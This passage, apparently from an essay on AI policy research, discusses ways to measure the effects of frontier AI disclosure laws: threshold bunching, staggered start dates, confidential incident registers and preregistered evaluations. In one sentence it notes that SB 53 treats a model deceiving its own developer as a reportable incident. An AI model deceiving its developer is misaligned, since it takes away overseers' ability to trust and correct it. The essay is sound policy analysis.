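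Avoidance spoils the comparison, but it also shows that companies find the rules costly. Bates used avoidance to estimate the cost of registration for hedge fund advisers. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* finds much less clustering at the $75 million threshold. There was none before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened accounting rules in 2002, a modest amount afterwards, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. The paper concludes that claims of a large burden are doubtful, but cautions that clustering does not measure the burden directly, because nobody can observe what it costs a company to hold down its float.

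The same caution applies to AI revenue. A developer heading for $600 million in revenue would have to turn away $100 million of sales to avoid SB 53's heavier duties. If it accepts the sales, we learn only that it expects the duties to cost less than the profit on them.

The computing threshold is easier to avoid. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in how to count computing power create loopholes. SB 53 closes one of them by including later fine-tuning in the total. But *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing thresholds ignore the computing a model uses when it answers questions. A developer could stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations and recover some of the lost performance by using more computing on each answer. Researchers would then find similar performance on both sides of the line, whether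 or not disclosure put developers at a disadvantage.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the effect on companies near the threshold, not on OpenAI or Anthropic. Changes to the threshold might provide better evidence, because a company could gain or lose duties without changing size. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions that decide which developers the law covers.

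### Laws that start on different dates

California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's follow in January 2027. The Illinois duties on safety frameworks and audits start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Researchers could use these dates in a staggered difference-in-differences study, comparing developers whose duties changed at each date with those whose duties did not change then.

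*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used this design to study programmers whose employer had ordered them to double their output. The programmers started using AI at different times, so the study aligned their records by each person's starting date. A simulation in the paper shows that aligning them by the date of the order would have hidden the jump in output.

With AI disclosure, too, the date a law takes effect may not match the date developers change their practices. Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and others may not have responded to the law at all. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found that explicit mentions of the EU's AI Act are still rare on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, and that some model pages include statements that the Act does not apply to them. Using the date each developer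 changed its practices would be more accurate, but it would reintroduce self-selection because developers choose that date.

The larger weakness is that a frontier developer usually operates in every state. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard. A company that complied with California's law in 2026 will change little when New York's takes effect, and hardly any comparable American developer will be exempt. Comparing California with Europe would be useful in principle, because the AI Act sends regulators some of the information that California makes public (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), but the largest developers are subject to both laws.

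Other rules are changing at the same time. In November 2026 California announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If developers slow down after those standards take effect, the standards could be the cause rather than the disclosure.

A regulator could design a better test by phasing in a new duty by lottery, so that half of the developers start a year before the rest. The groups would still be tiny, but the developers would not have chosen who went first.

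### A confidential register of training runs and incidents

A complete register would list every large training run at its start, then record its cost and whether the developer released the model, kept it for internal use or abandoned it. It would also list incidents. Researchers could then calculate success rates that included the failures, and compare developers that published a lot with those that published little. Form PF similarly let hedge fund researchers see funds that the public databases missed.

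Existing laws provide only parts of such a register. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer makes a model available, so developers don't have to report on models they abandon before release. The law counts an event as an incident only in certain cases, such as when someone suffers bodily injury, a catastrophic risk comes true, or a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A break-in that physically hurts nobody often won't qualify.

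Confidentiality would protect developers' trade secrets but makes the data harder to study. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and New York does too, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California must publish anonymized totals each year from 2027, but researchers can't use totals to link incidents to how open each developer was. If the state published figures for each developer without names, readers could probably guess many of the names. Approved researchers would need access to the full records under strict rules.

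The main weakness is that nobody could be sure the register was complete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that developers have reported every relevant training run. An auditor could compare reported runs with total chip use, but an unreported run could be easy to miss among experiments and customer use. A run of 10²⁶ operations might take about 69 million chip-hours, which is less than 1% of the 8.8 billion chip-hours a company with a million chips has each year.

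### Registering evaluations before the results

AI developers could copy a remedy that medicine has tried for selective reporting. Researchers register a trial publicly and declare its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. This makes it harder to measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that improved.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when registration had become mandatory.

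Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so the drugs had not necessarily become worse. If researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48–56%), close to the earlier 57%. Someone who only counted successes might have concluded that registration had severely harmed heart research. A similar rule for AI evaluations could make developers look less capable without making any model worse.

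Registration may not have caused the whole drop, though. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit. NHLBI staff also became much more involved in trial design. Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations less likely. For example, about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods, so the later treatments did not face a tougher comparison. They say their study cannot establish cause, because it covers few trials and many other things may have changed around 2000.

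The timing raises another doubt. Their data show that 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so many of the researchers probably registered after their trials were under way. Large trials in general also tend not to find a significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

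Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period give weaker results. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) found that trials registered late or not at all tended to report larger benefits, but the difference could have been due to chance. In *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*, nearly equal shares of registered and unregistered acupuncture trials reported significant results (53% and 56%). Registration probably explains some of the drop in the heart trials, but it would be a mistake to expect an effect that large everywhere.

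AI researchers have shown that they can register evaluations before the models exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tested 14 models. On 25 March 2026 it fixed the data, settings, scoring rules and criteria for choosing future models, and it then tested the six eligible models released later. A developer could likewise register its safety and capability tests before training finished, and publish every result. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues did not require registration as of late 2025, and that registration can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress.

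The main weakness is that a developer could run hundreds of tests in private and register only those its model passes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that registration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cost no longer limits how many analyses a researcher can try. It proposes that researchers also disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried, but this disclosure would still depend on their honesty.

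Late registration is a problem even in medicine. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that 63 of 312 registered trials in digestive and liver medicine were registered after they began. For AI, an outside evaluator could reduce both problems by writing new questions after the developer has committed to a final model and a scoring method. The developer could still practise on similar questions, but it could not drop the test after seeing the score.
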